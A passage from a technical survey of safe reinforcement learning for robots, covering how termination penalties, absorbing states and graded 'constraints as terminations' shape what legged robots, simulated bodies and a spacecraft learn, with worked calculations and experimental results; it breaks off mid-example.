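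Kostrikov and colleagues' remedy is to let the discriminator learn a reward for the absorbing state too. They add an indicator to the state that marks whether the episode has ended, and store the absorbing state in both the expert's and the agent's data. If the expert ends episodes by reaching a goal, the absorbing state earns a high reward. The value of the final step becomes

$$r(s_T,a_T)+\frac{\gamma\, r(s_a)}{1-\gamma}$$

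where $s_a$ is the absorbing state. Calculating this sum directly was much less stable than letting the critic learn it by bootstrapping. On two tasks where a simulated robot arm had to reach or push a block quickly, the always-positive reward failed completely despite 600 human demonstrations, while the corrected method learned quickly.

A reward that can take either sign does not remove the problem by itself. Early in training, the discriminator easily identifies the agent's steps, so most rewards are negative and the agent often learns to end episodes early before it learns to imitate anything. *DERAIL* (2020) tests for this kind of bias in an environment with three states. The agent can alternate between two of them until time runs out, or move to the third and end the episode. Every reward is +1 in one version and −1 in the other. An algorithm with a built-in bias towards longer or shorter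 episodes does well on one version and badly on the other.

### How large a penalty is enough

The threshold that Sun and colleagues proved sufficient for the ET-MDP's termination reward depends on the episode's length. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022) derive a threshold for tasks without a fixed length, which depends instead on how soon a violation occurs after it becomes unavoidable.

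Thomas and colleagues give the example of a car approaching a pedestrian. If the car is too fast and too close, it will hit the pedestrian even if it brakes immediately, so its state is irrecoverable before the collision happens. The collision must happen within the time the car needs to stop. More generally, they assume that a violation follows at most $H$ steps after the system enters an irrecoverable state.

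Let every reward lie between $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$, and let an unsafe state give a reward of $-C$ on every step forever, so that its value is $-C/(1-\gamma)$. An agent that takes an unsafe action can earn at most $r_{\max}$ on each of $H$ steps before the penalty begins:

$$\frac{r_{\max}(1-\gamma^H)-C\gamma^H}{1-\gamma}$$

An agent that takes a safe action can stay safe forever, which is worth at least $r_{\min}/(1-\gamma)$. The safe action is always better if the first quantity is smaller than the second. Multiplying both by $1-\gamma$ and solving for $C$ gives

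$$C>\frac{r_{\max}-r_{\min}}{\gamma^H}-r_{\max}$$

This example uses rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.99. The table converts the steps to seconds for a robot that, like Solo-12, makes 50 decisions a second.

| Longest delay before the violation | Smallest $C$ | Terminal value $-C/(1-\gamma)$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 steps (0.2 seconds) | 0.106 | −10.6 |
| 100 steps (2 seconds) | 1.73 | −173 |
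| 500 steps (10 seconds) | 151 | −15,100 |

In the first row, ten steps at a reward of 1 have a discounted value of 9.56. A terminal value of −10.6, discounted over ten steps, is worth −9.56, so it cancels the most that the agent could gain before falling. The required penalty grows exponentially with the delay because each step discounts it further. If the rewards lie between −1 and 0 instead, the terminal value for a ten-step delay has to be below −110.6. This is exactly 100 lower because receiving −1 on every step forever has a discounted value of −100.

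The bound is sufficient but often far from necessary, because it compares the best possible unsafe run with the worst possible safe one. If a robot can safely earn 0.6 per step, for a total of 60, falling within ten steps would be worse than staying safe even without a penalty. But to use the bound, the designer needs to know only the range of rewards and an upper limit on $H$, not the best safe policy.

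### Learning from imagined falls

Thomas and colleagues build the penalty into an algorithm called Safe Model-Based Policy Optimization. It learns a model of the robot's dynamics, so that many of the falls it learns from are simulated predictions. Each round of training has four steps:

1. Run the policy for one episode and store the data.
2. Retrain a group of neural networks that predict the next state and reward.
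3. Recalculate $C$ from the smallest and largest rewards observed so far.
4. Start from stored states, predict ten steps ahead with the networks, and train the policy and critic on a mixture of 10% real and 90% predicted steps.

The designer supplies a test for unsafe states but doesn't have to say which states are irrecoverable. Thomas and colleagues prove a guarantee for a version that considers a set of possible next states and plans for the worst of them. If the true next state is always in the set, and some action has a worst-case value of at least $r_{\min}/(1-\gamma)$, then the action the agent picks is safe. The guarantee doesn't cover the algorithm they tested, which averaged over the networks' predictions because planning for the worst was probably too cautious and hurt exploration.

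The experiments used four simulated bodies: a hopper, an ant, a humanoid, and a running cheetah whose head must not touch the ground. A violation ended the episode. The survival bonus was removed from the first three tasks because it would have encouraged safety through the ordinary reward. Over five runs per algorithm, the method earned rewards similar to or better than those of four safe-learning algorithms that had no dynamics model, with a fraction of the violations.

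Some of that advantage comes from having a model, so a more informative comparison is with the same kind of model-based learner with $C=0$, which also learned quickly but violated the constraints more often. In a further test with fixed values of $C$, a larger penalty substantially reduced violations but slowed the growth in reward. Violations still occur during training with this method because the networks have to learn from real data what leads to a fall.

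### Safe value functions

*Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) argues that, in theory, a penalty cannot be too large. The argument uses the viability kernel, the set of all states from which some controller can avoid failure forever. For a walking robot, the kernel contains every combination of posture and speed from which the robot can still keep its balance. Every state outside the kernel is either a failure or a state from which failure can't be avoided.

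Let $p$ be a penalty that the agent pays once, on failing. If every state outside the kernel leads to failure within $T_f$ steps, and rewards there are at most $R$, then the value of any such state is at most

$$R\,\frac{1-\gamma^{T_f+1}}{1-\gamma}-p\,\gamma^{T_f}$$

The value of leaving the viability kernel falls without limit as the penalty $p$ rises. The value of a safe controller inside the kernel doesn't fall, because that controller never incurs the penalty. Above some finite threshold, leaving the kernel is therefore always worse than staying, so every optimal controller is safe from every viable state and achieves the highest return a safe controller can. Raising the penalty further doesn't change which controllers are optimal.

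The theorem needs bounded rewards, deterministic dynamics, a limit on the time to failure, and a learner that finds the exact optimum. The basic version also assumes failure is permanent. If the system can recover, as it can after a torque spike, the threshold has to be higher to outweigh the reward the agent can still collect after failing.

Massiani and colleagues calculated the threshold for a simulated satellite that must neither crash nor drift out of radio range, using a discount of 0.6. The result depended strongly on how they wrote the ordinary reward:

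| Ordinary reward | Penalty needed |
|---|---|
| 1 at the target orbit and at rest, 0 elsewhere | Any above 0 |
| 1 near the target distance, at any speed | 111 |
| −1 at high speed, minus the square of the thrust | 136 |

The second reward function gives the satellite a positive reward even when it is moving too fast to avoid failure, and the third gives it a negative reward in safe states. Both make leaving the kernel more attractive, so the penalty has to be about a hundred times as large as an ordinary reward. The short horizon makes this worse, because a discount factor of 0.6 reduces a penalty ten steps away to 0.6% of its size.

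This suggests applying a moderate penalty earlier instead of a huge one. When one irrecoverable state leads to another, Massiani and colleagues recommend penalising the first. For a falling robot, the designer could end the episode when the body tilts past the point of recovery instead of waiting for it to hit the ground. This shortens the delay $T_f$, so there is less discounting between the mistake and the penalty.

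### When some risk is allowed

A fixed penalty works less well if the requirement permits some failures, as with the delivery robot's ramps. In an example from Massiani and colleagues, an agent can stay safe for no reward or take a risky action that earns 1 and then fails. The risk limit allows it to take the risky action 10% of the time. The agent prefers to take it every time if the penalty is below 10, and never if the penalty is above 10. At exactly 10, all probabilities of taking it are equally good, so nothing steers the agent to the permitted 10%.

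When the dynamics are random, Massiani and colleagues expect their result to hold if the kernel contains only states from which a controller can avoid failure whatever the disturbance. If no such states exist, as when a walking robot can be shoved arbitrarily hard, they expect penalising failure to lead to worse policies and suggest limiting the risk of failure instead.

Thomas and colleagues sketch an extension to random systems, but it has an error. They call an action unsafe if its chance of eventually causing a violation is at least $\epsilon$ whatever the agent does next, and let $q$ be the least chance that the violation comes within $H$ steps. Their formula for $C$ divides by $q\gamma^H-\epsilon$. They also state that $q$ cannot exceed $\epsilon$, so this divisor is negative and dividing by it reverses the inequality. For rewards between 0 and 1, no penalty satisfies the reversed inequality.

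Discounting shrinks the penalty for late failures. Suppose one action has a 9% chance of an immediate fall and another has an 11% chance of a fall 100 steps later. With a discount of 0.99, the first lowers the expected return by 9% of the penalty and the second by only about 4%. A larger penalty makes the agent prefer the second action more strongly, even though that action is more likely to end in a fall.

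### Why very large penalties still cause trouble

By the theorem, a larger penalty doesn't change the best policy, but a learner has to find that policy from imperfect estimates. With a neural network, changing the value of unsafe states also changes the estimates for safe states that look similar. Massiani and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis does not hold in this case, and they expect the smallest sufficient penalty to be the best choice.

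A large penalty can also dominate the critic's training. Critics usually minimise squared error, so one fall with an error of 500 adds as much to the loss as 250,000 ordinary steps with an error of 1. The critic may then fit rare falls at the expense of the small differences between good and mediocre steps. *Viability of Future Actions* warns of numerical instability when large penalties are combined with approximate value functions.

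A large failure penalty can also make an agent too timid to learn. For example, a robot learning to jump a gap might receive a reward of 20 for each success and succeed in 30% of its early attempts. With a failure penalty of 5, an attempt is worth 2.5 on average, so the robot keeps practising. With a penalty of 100, an attempt is worth −64, so the robot learns not to jump. With enough practice it might succeed 99% of the time, which would make jumping worthwhile under either penalty, but a robot trained with the larger penalty never gets that practice.

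*Light-Loco-Parkour* (2026) describes this kind of timidity in a walking robot. With a standard reward for following the commanded velocity, the robot never crossed the difficult terrain. Adding a reward whenever its forward speed was within a band around the command solved the problem. The extra reward encourages the robot to attempt the terrain without reducing the penalty for failure.

Agents trained with an entropy bonus keep some chance of taking an unsafe action under any finite penalty. However, *Viability of Future Actions* proves that if the penalty is above a finite threshold, always taking the policy's most likely action is safe. That threshold rises with the size of the entropy bonus, so a designer has to choose the penalty and the bonus together. In tests on a hopper with a penalty of 500, a larger bonus made the trained policy more resistant to random disturbances but slowed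 its gait. In some runs, the agent learned to stand still and collect the reward for staying healthy.

### Penalising relative to the expected future

A fixed penalty has to be worse than continuing from every state where an episode might fail, and the value of continuing changes during training. Zhao and colleagues replace it with value-bootstrapped terminations, which measure the penalty from the critic's current estimate. On the last step, they change the reward to

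$$\hat r_T\leftarrow \hat r_T+\gamma V(s_T)+\begin{cases}-\sigma & \text{for a bad ending, such as a fall}\\ +\sigma & \text{for a good ending, such as reaching a goal}\\ 0 & \text{for a neutral ending, such as a time limit}\end{cases}$$

The term $\gamma V(s_T)$ makes ending the episode worth as much as continuing it, and $\sigma$ then makes ending worse or better by a fixed amount. The method uses $\sigma=5$ for every task, which is possible because it first rescales the ordinary rewards by their typical variation.

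The table shows why the sign of the ordinary reward no longer matters. It lists the target for a step on which the robot falls, assuming the critic still assigns the fallen robot the value of continuing.

| Rule for a fall | Reward −1 per step (continuing is worth −100) | Reward +1 per step (continuing is worth 100) |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | −1 | 1 |
| Fixed penalty of 50 | −51 | −49 |
| Value-bootstrapped, $\sigma=5$ | −105 | 95 |

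With negative rewards, the first two rules make falling better than continuing. The third makes it worse by 5 in both columns.

That loss can grow during training. If the critic always gives the fallen robot the same value as the robot just before the fall, the value in the positive-reward case converges to the solution of $v=1+0.99v-5$, which is −400 instead of 100. This is the amplified shift of 500 that Zhao and colleagues mention. The penalty therefore depends on how the critic extrapolates to a state from which no episode continues. The printed pseudo-code for the ET-MDP has the same dependence, apparently by accident.

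Zhao and colleagues compared the method with a hand-tuned penalty, running each five times on a task where a simulated Booster T1 humanoid has to stand up from the ground. By the end, the new method had a larger share of episodes that lasted until the time limit, with fewer bad terminations, and its results varied much less between runs. Zhao and colleagues used the same $\sigma$ on their other tasks, which supports the claim that the method needs little tuning, but they published the direct comparison only for the standing-up task.

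The method gives no guarantee like the one from Thomas and colleagues. A lunge that earned an extra 1 on each of the ten steps before a fall would gain 9.56 after discounting. A $\sigma$ of 5 subtracts less than that, so the lunge would still be a net gain unless the critic had already learned to give the fallen robot a low value. The critic's errors can also feed back into its own targets. Zhao and colleagues advise watching the critic's training error after turning the method on and, if it rises, reducing $\sigma$ or correcting the ordinary rewards first.

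## Making termination proportional to the violation

If the torque limit is 3 newton-metres, a rule that stops counting reward at the first violation treats a torque of 3.01 the same as a torque of 6. Constraints as Terminations (CaT), by Chane-Sane and colleagues, removes only a share of the future reward, and the share grows with the size of the violation. The robot keeps moving after a violation, so it also learns which actions bring the torque back down.

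### From a violation to a termination probability

Let $\delta_t$ be the termination probability at step $t$, which is one minus the continuation probability. CaT maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\Big(\prod_{t'=0}^{t}\gamma\,(1-\delta_{t'})\Big)\, r(s_t,a_t)\Big]$$

At each violation, CaT multiplies the reward on that step and on every later one by $1-\delta$. On average, this gives the same result as having the learner stop counting reward with probability $\delta$ at each violation, but without the randomness.

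The termination probability depends on how far each constraint $i$ is past its limit:

$$\delta=\max_i\; p_i^{\max}\,\text{clip}\Big(\frac{c_i^+}{c_i^{\max}},\,0,\,1\Big)$$

Here $c_i^+$ is the size of the violation, or zero if there is none, and $c_i^{\max}$ is a running estimate of the largest violation of that constraint in recent data. The designer chooses $p_i^{\max}$, the highest termination probability the constraint can cause. The clip keeps the ratio between 0 and 1.

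Suppose a joint exceeds its torque limit by 0.5 newton-metres, the running maximum is 2 and the maximum probability is 0.25. Then $\delta=0.25\times 0.5/2=0.0625$. If the robot earns 1 per step with a discount of 0.99, walking within the limits is worth 100. If the violation never stops, the value satisfies

$$V=(1-0.0625)(1+0.99V)$$

which gives about 13. The table compares this with a rule that sets $\delta=1$ for any violation.

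| Duration of the 0.5 overload | Value under CaT | Value with $\delta=1$ |
|---|---|---|
| No overload | 100 | 100 |
| One step | 93.75 | 0 |
| Ten steps | 54 | 0 |
| Every step | 13 | 0 |

The zeros in the last column are a problem for a robot that needs several steps to correct an overload. An action that cuts the overload from 0.5 to 0.1 has the same value as one that doubles it. Under CaT, one step with an overload of 0.1 leaves a value of 98.75, compared with 93.75 for an overload of 0.5, so the robot can learn to correct the overload gradually.

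The loss also depends on how much reward the robot can still expect. A steady walker loses 6.25 from the one-step overload, but a robot that will fall in ten steps, and so has a value of about 9.6, loses only 0.6. CaT therefore penalizes a violation less when the robot is already doing badly.

### The change to PPO

CaT adds three operations between collecting a batch of data and updating the policy:

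1. Calculate $\delta$ for every step from the recorded constraint values.
2. Multiply each reward by $1-\delta$.
3. Store $\delta$ in place of the done flag.

The one-step target becomes

$$y=(1-\delta)\big(r+\gamma V(s')\big)$$

The rest of PPO stays the same, although Chane-Sane and colleagues had to modify their PPO library slightly because it was written for done flags that are either true or false.

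The algorithm listing correctly multiplies the rewards by $1-\delta$. The sentence describing it uses $\delta$ instead, which would reward the robot only while it was breaking a limit, so the listing is the version to copy. The listing also overwrites every done flag, so an implementation needs a separate marker for physical resets to keep credit from passing between episodes.

Because $1-\delta$ shrinks losses as well as gains, the method assumes non-negative rewards. *SoloParkour* adds a survival bonus of 0.5 per step and raises any negative total to zero. *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* raises a related concern about penalties inside the reward. If the reward includes a penalty for power use, a violation with $\delta=0.25$ also cuts that penalty by a quarter, and high torque tends to cause both the power use and the violation. The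 paper instead rewards low power use, so a violation can never raise the return. As with the penalty, though, the incentive to save power weakens during a violation and disappears at $\delta=1$.

### Hard limits, soft limits and the running maximum

Chane-Sane and colleagues treat knee and body collisions and foot impact forces as hard constraints, with $p^{\max}=1$. They treat the others, including torque, as soft constraints and raise $p^{\max}$ for these from 0.05 to 0.25 during training. The permanent overload in the example leaves a value of 44 at 0.05, compared with 13 at 0.25. An early policy can therefore earn a useful amount of reward while it still breaks limits, and the penalty for breaking them grows as the policy improves.

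Under the formula, violating a hard constraint eliminates all later reward only when the violation reaches the running maximum, although *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* describes any violation as doing so. A collision recorded as yes or no always reaches that maximum, but a foot force that exceeds its limit by a tenth of the running maximum gives a $\delta$ of 0.1.

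After each batch, CaT updates the running maximum with a decay rate $\tau$ between 0 and 1:

$$c_i^{\max}\leftarrow \tau\, c_i^{\max}+(1-\tau)\max_{\text{batch}} c_i^+$$

This scaling lets the designer combine more than 60 constraints in different units without choosing a scale for each. It also keeps the signal strong as violations shrink. If the running maximum falls from 2 to 0.5, the same 0.5 overload has a termination probability of 0.25 instead of 0.0625. The objective therefore changes during training, because the same violation is penalized more heavily later on.

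Taking the largest term over all constraints, instead of adding the terms up, means that a robot that breaks five limits is penalized only for the worst violation. The designer can therefore add constraints without retuning the others. The drawback is that a robot far over one limit gets no extra penalty for going slightly over another.

A few extreme violations can also raise the running maximum so much that ordinary ones barely affect the termination probability. With a running maximum of 50, the 0.5 overload has a termination probability of 0.0025. *SoloParkour* takes the square root of each violation first, which raises the probability to 0.025.

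The running maximum causes a different problem in tasks with distinct phases. Belmonte-Baeza, Redondo-Verdú and colleagues (2026), in *Phase-Gated Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, trained a simulated two-armed spacecraft to approach a tumbling piece of debris, press on it from both sides and stop its rotation. The spacecraft moves at about 0.1 metres per second during the approach but should stay below 0.01 while it holds the debris. If the stricter limit always applied, every approach would exceed it by about 0.09, and the running maximum would settle there. A drift of 0.01 over the limit during capture would then have a termination probability of

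$$0.25\times\frac{0.01}{0.09}\approx 0.03$$

They replaced the single constraint with two. A loose limit of 0.08 applies throughout, while a tight limit of 0.01 applies only during contact and has its own running maximum. With the maximum termination probability for the tight limit set to 0.5, the same drift now has a termination probability of about 0.5.

The trained policy succeeded in 99.5% of 1,000 simulated trials. A version with one constraint, whose limit switched from loose to tight on contact, succeeded in 23.8%. This is strong evidence for separate constraints, but it doesn't fully confirm the explanation, because an approach at 0.1 metres per second in the switching version exceeds the loose limit by only 0.02. The running maximum should therefore distort the capture phase much less than in the calculation above.

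### Solo-12 in simulation and on the real robot

Chane-Sane and colleagues first compared four methods for walking on flat ground in simulation, with four training runs each.

| Method | Total reward | Time with a torque violation |
|---|---|---|
| CaT | 682.9 | 0.5% |
| Penalty method (N-P3O) | 593.2 | 8% |
| ET-MDP rule | 0 | Not applicable |
| CaT with every constraint hard | 0 | Not applicable |

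N-P3O adds penalties for constraint costs to PPO's training objective. The researchers used their own reproduction of N-P3O, which struggled to converge until they turned its constraints on foot timing and foot contacts into rewards. They suggest that CaT learns faster, so the gap might narrow with longer training.

The ET-MDP version set $\delta=1$ whenever the robot broke any constraint. An untrained robot breaks at least one of its 60 or more constraints almost all the time, so it receives no reward to distinguish better actions from worse ones. This version was a modified CaT, not the full method of Sun and colleagues, which uses a recurrent network. The result is good evidence against applying a binary cut-off to dozens of constraints at once, but not against ending an episode when a robot falls.

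The version in the last row still had graded termination but failed, so making termination proportional to the violation was not enough on this robot. The low maximum probability for soft constraints also mattered. With so many constraints, at least one is probably near its running maximum early in training, and if its $p^{\max}$ is 1, almost all the reward disappears.

The researchers then trained policies for rough ground and tested them on the real Solo-12, on a course with stairs, a slope and a 24-centimetre platform about as high as the robot's body. Four separately trained policies per version made ten attempts at each obstacle, including the stairs both forwards and sideways. Motion-capture cameras tracked the robot so its computer could look up the height of the ground around it.

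| Version | Average success | Time with a torque violation |
|---|---|---|
| Following the commanded speed earns a reward | 79.4% | 0.5% |
| Following the commanded speed is a constraint | 90.6% | 1.7% |
| Speed reward, with style constraints active everywhere | 34.4% | 3.7% |

Most of the difference between the first two versions came from the sideways stairs, where success was 42.5% with the speed reward and 85% with the speed constraint. Robots trained with the reward often did not walk onto those stairs. Treating slow movement as a violation penalized staying off the stairs more heavily, and the robots then committed more torque violations to get across.

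The third version enforced constraints on walking style even on the obstacles. One of these constraints required the body to stay level, which isn't possible while climbing onto a platform. The other two versions switched these constraints off on uneven ground. A designer should therefore check that a limit makes sense in every situation where it applies, because graded termination can't resolve a contradiction between the task and its constraints.

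*SoloParkour* extended CaT to an off-policy learner that controls the robot from depth-camera images. The learner drew half of each batch from its own experience and half from the experience of an earlier policy with direct access to the terrain's shape. In simulation, the visual policy violated the torque constraint less than 4% of the time on most obstacle levels, counting only successful crossings. Training it without CaT gave higher completion rates but far more violations.

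The real robot climbed a 40-centimetre step in 85% of attempts, jumped a 35-centimetre gap in 70% and crawled under an obstacle in every attempt. The policy respected the motor limits but probably drew more current than the batteries could supply, which may have damaged them. CaT can discourage only the violations that the designer measures, and the researchers had not anticipated this problem, so they had included no battery constraint.

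### The survival constraint

CaT starts from the requirement that the probability of a violation stay below some threshold $\epsilon$, but $\epsilon$ does not appear in the formula for $\delta$ or in the algorithm. A designer who wants violations on at most 1% of steps has to choose $p^{\max}$, train a policy and measure how often it violates the constraint.

Milosevic and colleagues worked out which constraint this type of objective does correspond to. They call their framework stochastic decision horizons. It uses the continuation probability $\alpha=1-\delta$, which in their experiments is

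$$\alpha=\exp\Big(-\lambda\sum_i c_i\Big)$$

where $c_i\ge 0$ is the size of each violation and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the effect. Unlike CaT's formula, this one adds the violations together and has no running maximum. With $\lambda=0.2$, one violation of 0.5 gives $\alpha=0.905$, and two at the same time give 0.819. As in CaT, the learner multiplies both the current reward and the next value by $\alpha$.

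To see the constraint, imagine choosing a random step $T$ at which to inspect the run, where step $t$ has probability $(1-\gamma)\gamma^t$. On every step up to $T$, a coin comes up "continue" with probability $\alpha$. Let $B_T$ be 1 if every toss came up "continue" and 0 otherwise. The constrained problem is

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[B_T\, r(s_T,a_T)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{P}_\pi(B_T=1)\ge\rho$$

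The constraint requires a survival probability of at least $\rho$. "Survival" here refers to the imaginary coin, not to whether the robot stays upright. In the torque example, a permanent overload with $\alpha=0.9375$ has a survival probability of $0.01\times 13$, or about 13%, even if the robot walks without ever falling.

This constraint has a convenient property. Adding a constant $\kappa$ to every reward adds exactly $\kappa$ times the survival probability to the objective:

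$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[B_T(r_T+\kappa)\big]=\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[B_T r_T\big]+\kappa\,\mathbb{P}_\pi(B_T=1)$$

A constant reward accumulates only until the run ends. In the torque example, adding 1 to every reward raises the value of a policy with no violations by 100, but raises that of one with a permanent overload by only 13. The Lagrangian method for this constraint therefore amounts to adding its multiplier $\eta$ to every reward. One multiplier is enough for any number of limits on the robot, because they all enter through $\alpha$.

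Some reward functions already contain such a constant. For their walking experiments, Milosevic and colleagues used a reward of 1 minus muscle effort, so the 1 acts as a survival bonus and they set $\eta$ to zero. To test whether the effort term was reducing survival, they trained one of the models on survival alone. This gave a survival probability of 68.3%, compared with 69.1% for the ordinary objective, and a larger average violation. The bonus therefore seems strong enough in that model, though the test used only three training runs. A designer who wants a particular value of $\rho$ still has to adjust $\eta$ during training, and the researchers leave a full test of that procedure to future work.

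### What continues after termination

Many learning algorithms penalize the policy for departing from a reference policy, to keep its actions varied or its updates small. With graded termination, the designer must decide whether this penalty also stops when the reward does. Milosevic and colleagues develop an algorithm for each option.

With an absorbing state, which AS-SAC uses, a failed coin toss ends the whole decision process, so later actions carry no charge. AS-SAC is a version of the standard algorithm Soft Actor-Critic. With virtual termination, which VT-MPO uses, the reward stops, but later actions still carry the charge. VT-MPO is based on an algorithm that limits how far each update can move the policy. If $\alpha$ is 0.9375 on each of ten steps, the run has a 52% chance of surviving all ten. The absorbing-state version then gives the next charge 52% of its usual discounted weight,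 while the virtual version gives it the full weight.

Both versions calculate the task reward in the same way. The difference matters because a constant penalty in the absorbing-state version (AS-SAC) acts like a constant reward, and so changes the incentive to survive. Ordinary Soft Actor-Critic can drop such a constant without changing the best policy. The researchers give a counterexample in which dropping it from AS-SAC does change the best policy, although dropping it made no consistent difference across their eight benchmark tasks.

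### Survival and total cost

A survival probability cannot in general replace a cost budget. Let $G$ be the total violation up to the random step $T$. With the exponential formula, the two quantities are

$$\text{survival}=\mathbb{E}\big[e^{-\lambda G}\big],\qquad \text{expected discounted cost}=\mathbb{E}[G]$$

A high survival probability does not limit the expected cost. Suppose that $\lambda=0.2$ and that $G$ is 0 with probability 90% and 100 otherwise. The survival probability is then 90% and the expected cost is 10. If $G$ is 10,000 instead of 100 in the bad outcomes, the expected cost rises to 1,000, but the survival probability is still 90% because $e^{-\lambda G}$ was already almost zero at $G=100$.

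To describe when the two measures agree, Milosevic and colleagues define a violation-depth profile. For each amount $b$, it gives the expected discounted number of steps on which the accumulated violation is at least $b$:

$$\Omega_\pi(b)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t\,\mathbf{1}\{G_t\ge b\}\Big]$$

The expected cost is proportional to the area under this curve. Survival depends on a weighted area, in which greater depths count less. With $\lambda=0.2$, a depth of 20 has less than 2% of the weight of a depth near zero.

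The two measures agree if the profile falls exponentially with a single scale $\tau$ and starts at $1/(1-\gamma)$. The expected cost is then $\tau$, and survival is $1/(1+\lambda\tau)$. With $\lambda=0.2$, keeping the discounted cost below 25 is equivalent to keeping survival above one sixth. The starting height reflects how likely any violation is before the random step, so if violations are rare but severe, the profile can fall exponentially and still start far too low.

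### Muscle-driven walking

Milosevic and colleagues tested VT-MPO on three simulated human bodies with 18, 22 and 90 muscles. The constraints covered walking speed, force on the ground, torque at the ends of the joints' range and the share of muscles active at once. The continuation strength $\lambda$ rose from 0 to 0.2 over the first 5 million steps. They compared VT-MPO with Effort Weight Adaptation, which changes the penalty for muscle effort during training according to how well the body is walking.

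The researchers measured how closely each gait matched recorded human walking. For each method, they reported the point in training with the highest average over three runs.

| Body | VT-MPO | Effort Weight Adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| 18 muscles | 75.9% at 4 million steps | 75.8% at 20 million |
| 22 muscles | 70.1% at 31 million | 69.3% at 41 million |
| 90 muscles | 62.9% at 21 million | 64.6% at 90 million |

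The two methods' best gaits were about equally realistic, and VT-MPO reached its best one earlier on every body. Neither method was training to match human gait, so the best match could occur at any point, and the researchers warn against reading the step counts, such as 21 million versus 90 million, as learning speeds. The smoother training curves are better evidence for VT-MPO. On the 90-muscle body, its best score also varied less between runs, with a standard deviation of 2.1 percentage points compared with 4.7.

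The method first needed an extensive search for the constraint limits that gave the most human-like gait, and the knee limit mattered most. AS-SAC reached a match of nearly 90% on the simplest body in its successful runs but was less reliable. In a simpler test with only a speed constraint, it never learned to walk in one of its three runs on the 90-muscle body.

### Mixed results on tasks with a cost budget

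Safety Gymnasium is a set of simulated tasks with a standard cost budget, so it tests how well a survival objective works when the real requirement is a limit on expected cost. Milosevic and colleagues trained on eight of its tasks for a million steps with a cost limit of 25. The table gives reward and cost for four of them, with constrained policy optimization for comparison.

| Task | AS-SAC | VT-MPO | Constrained policy optimization |
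|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 2,779 at 0.4 | 829 at 1.3 | 1,522 at 20.0 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,608 at 0.2 | 2,021 at 1.6 | 1,163 at 18.2 |
| PointGoal | 25.6 at 57.6 | 15.6 at 59.6 | 8.2 at 32.8 |
| CarButton | 0.1 at 311 | 15.5 at 303 | −0.8 at 41.0 |

On the two running tasks, AS-SAC earned much more reward than constrained policy optimization and had almost no violations. Part of this advantage comes from reusing old data, which helps when training is short. The best published result on Ant after 10 million steps is a reward of about 3,297 with a constraint cost of 23.6. AS-SAC left nearly all of its budget unused, as expected, because its objective discourages every violation and does not track the remaining budget.

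In CarButton, a simulated car has to press the correct button while avoiding hazards. No method met the cost limit after a million steps, and both survival methods had higher costs than the same kind of learner with no constraint, which averaged 250. Changing $\lambda$ did not produce a useful compromise. At 0.005, AS-SAC earned a reward of 11.3 with a cost of 232. At 0.1, both reward and cost were zero, and at 0.2 the cost rose to 143 with almost no reward. After 3 million steps, AS-SAC met the limit in CarButton, with a cost of 4.0, but its reward was −1.6. It improved more in PointGoal, reaching a reward of 18.1 with a cost of 23.3.

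This was partly predictable from the violation-depth profiles. The researchers calculated them from policies trained without constraints, where a starting height of 100 would match the single-scale case. Ant and HalfCheetah were fairly close, at 77 and 81. CarButton had the right exponential shape but started at 21, which suggests only about a 21% chance of any violation before the random step. But AS-SAC also did very well on Humanoid, where the profile was inconclusive because violations were rare. So a good match supports using survival in place of a cost budget, but a poor match doesn't mean the method will fail.

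### When the best policy still violates a limit

Graded termination puts a price on a violation, so a policy can gain by paying it. Suppose that following the limits is worth $V$ and that a one-step violation brings additional reward worth $g$. The violation pays if $(1-\delta)(V+g)>V$, or

$$g>\frac{\delta}{1-\delta}\,V$$

With $V=100$, the 0.5 newton-metre overload is worthwhile if it gains more than 6.7. An overload of 0.05 has a termination probability of only 0.00625, so it is worthwhile if it gains more than 0.63. This required gain rises if the robot stops making larger overloads and the running maximum falls, but it stays finite for a soft constraint. If the best policy includes a violation, training longer will not remove it.

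*Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* states this limitation and gives an example. In simulated lunar gravity, a four-legged robot with an arm had to reach targets up to 2.5 metres away within ten seconds, with a soft speed limit of 0.25 metres per second. It could reach the furthest targets in time without speeding only if it moved at exactly that speed for the whole episode. The trained policy exceeded the limit 11.58% of the time on easy ground, compared with 21.79% without the speed constraint. Allowing more time or choosing nearer targets would remove the conflict between reaching the target and obeying the speed limit.

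The other limits conflicted less with the task. The robot exceeded its knee torque limit 0.006% of the time, compared with 13.92% for a policy trained without soft constraints. It had no falls, forbidden contacts or excessive foot impacts in 5,000 simulated episodes. These percentages measure how often the robot exceeded a limit but not by how much, so the excesses behind the 11.58% could all be trivial or could include serious ones.

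A violation rate can also be nonzero simply because no policy could meet the constraint immediately. The spacecraft of Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues exceeded the limit on the debris's rotation on 3.55% of steps because that limit takes effect at first contact, when the debris is still spinning. The spacecraft also exceeded its contact-force limit on 0.27% of steps, mainly when it first pressed on the debris, even though that constraint had a maximum termination probability of 0.9. If a single excessive force could break the debris apart, a low average rate would not be enough, and the spacecraft would need a separate controller that limits the force directly.

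## Deciding whether training continues after a violation

CaT lets the simulated robot carry on after a violation, so part of the training data comes from steps that a good policy would never produce. These steps are useful if the robot can still recover. For example, a robot that overloads a joint can learn within a few steps how to reduce the load. Steps from an untrained robot lying on its back are less useful, because it mostly kicks without getting up.

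Ending the episode at each fall gives the robot more attempts at walking. If training is limited to a million simulated steps and the early policy falls after about 100, the robot gets about 10,000 attempts, compared with 1,000 if every episode runs to 1,000 steps. In the longer episodes, the robot spends most of its time lying on the ground, as in Sun and colleagues' walking tests. Those steps are mostly wasted unless the robot will have to get up by itself, which it can learn to do only from steps spent on the ground.

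### Value estimates on either side of the limit

Take a walking robot whose episodes end when it tilts more than 30 degrees. At 28 degrees it can take a long stride, which has a 50% chance of carrying it past the limit. Suppose that it could still regain its balance from there 80% of the time, that steady walking is worth 100, and that a fall is worth 0. With a reward of 1 per step and a discount of 0.99, the long stride is worth

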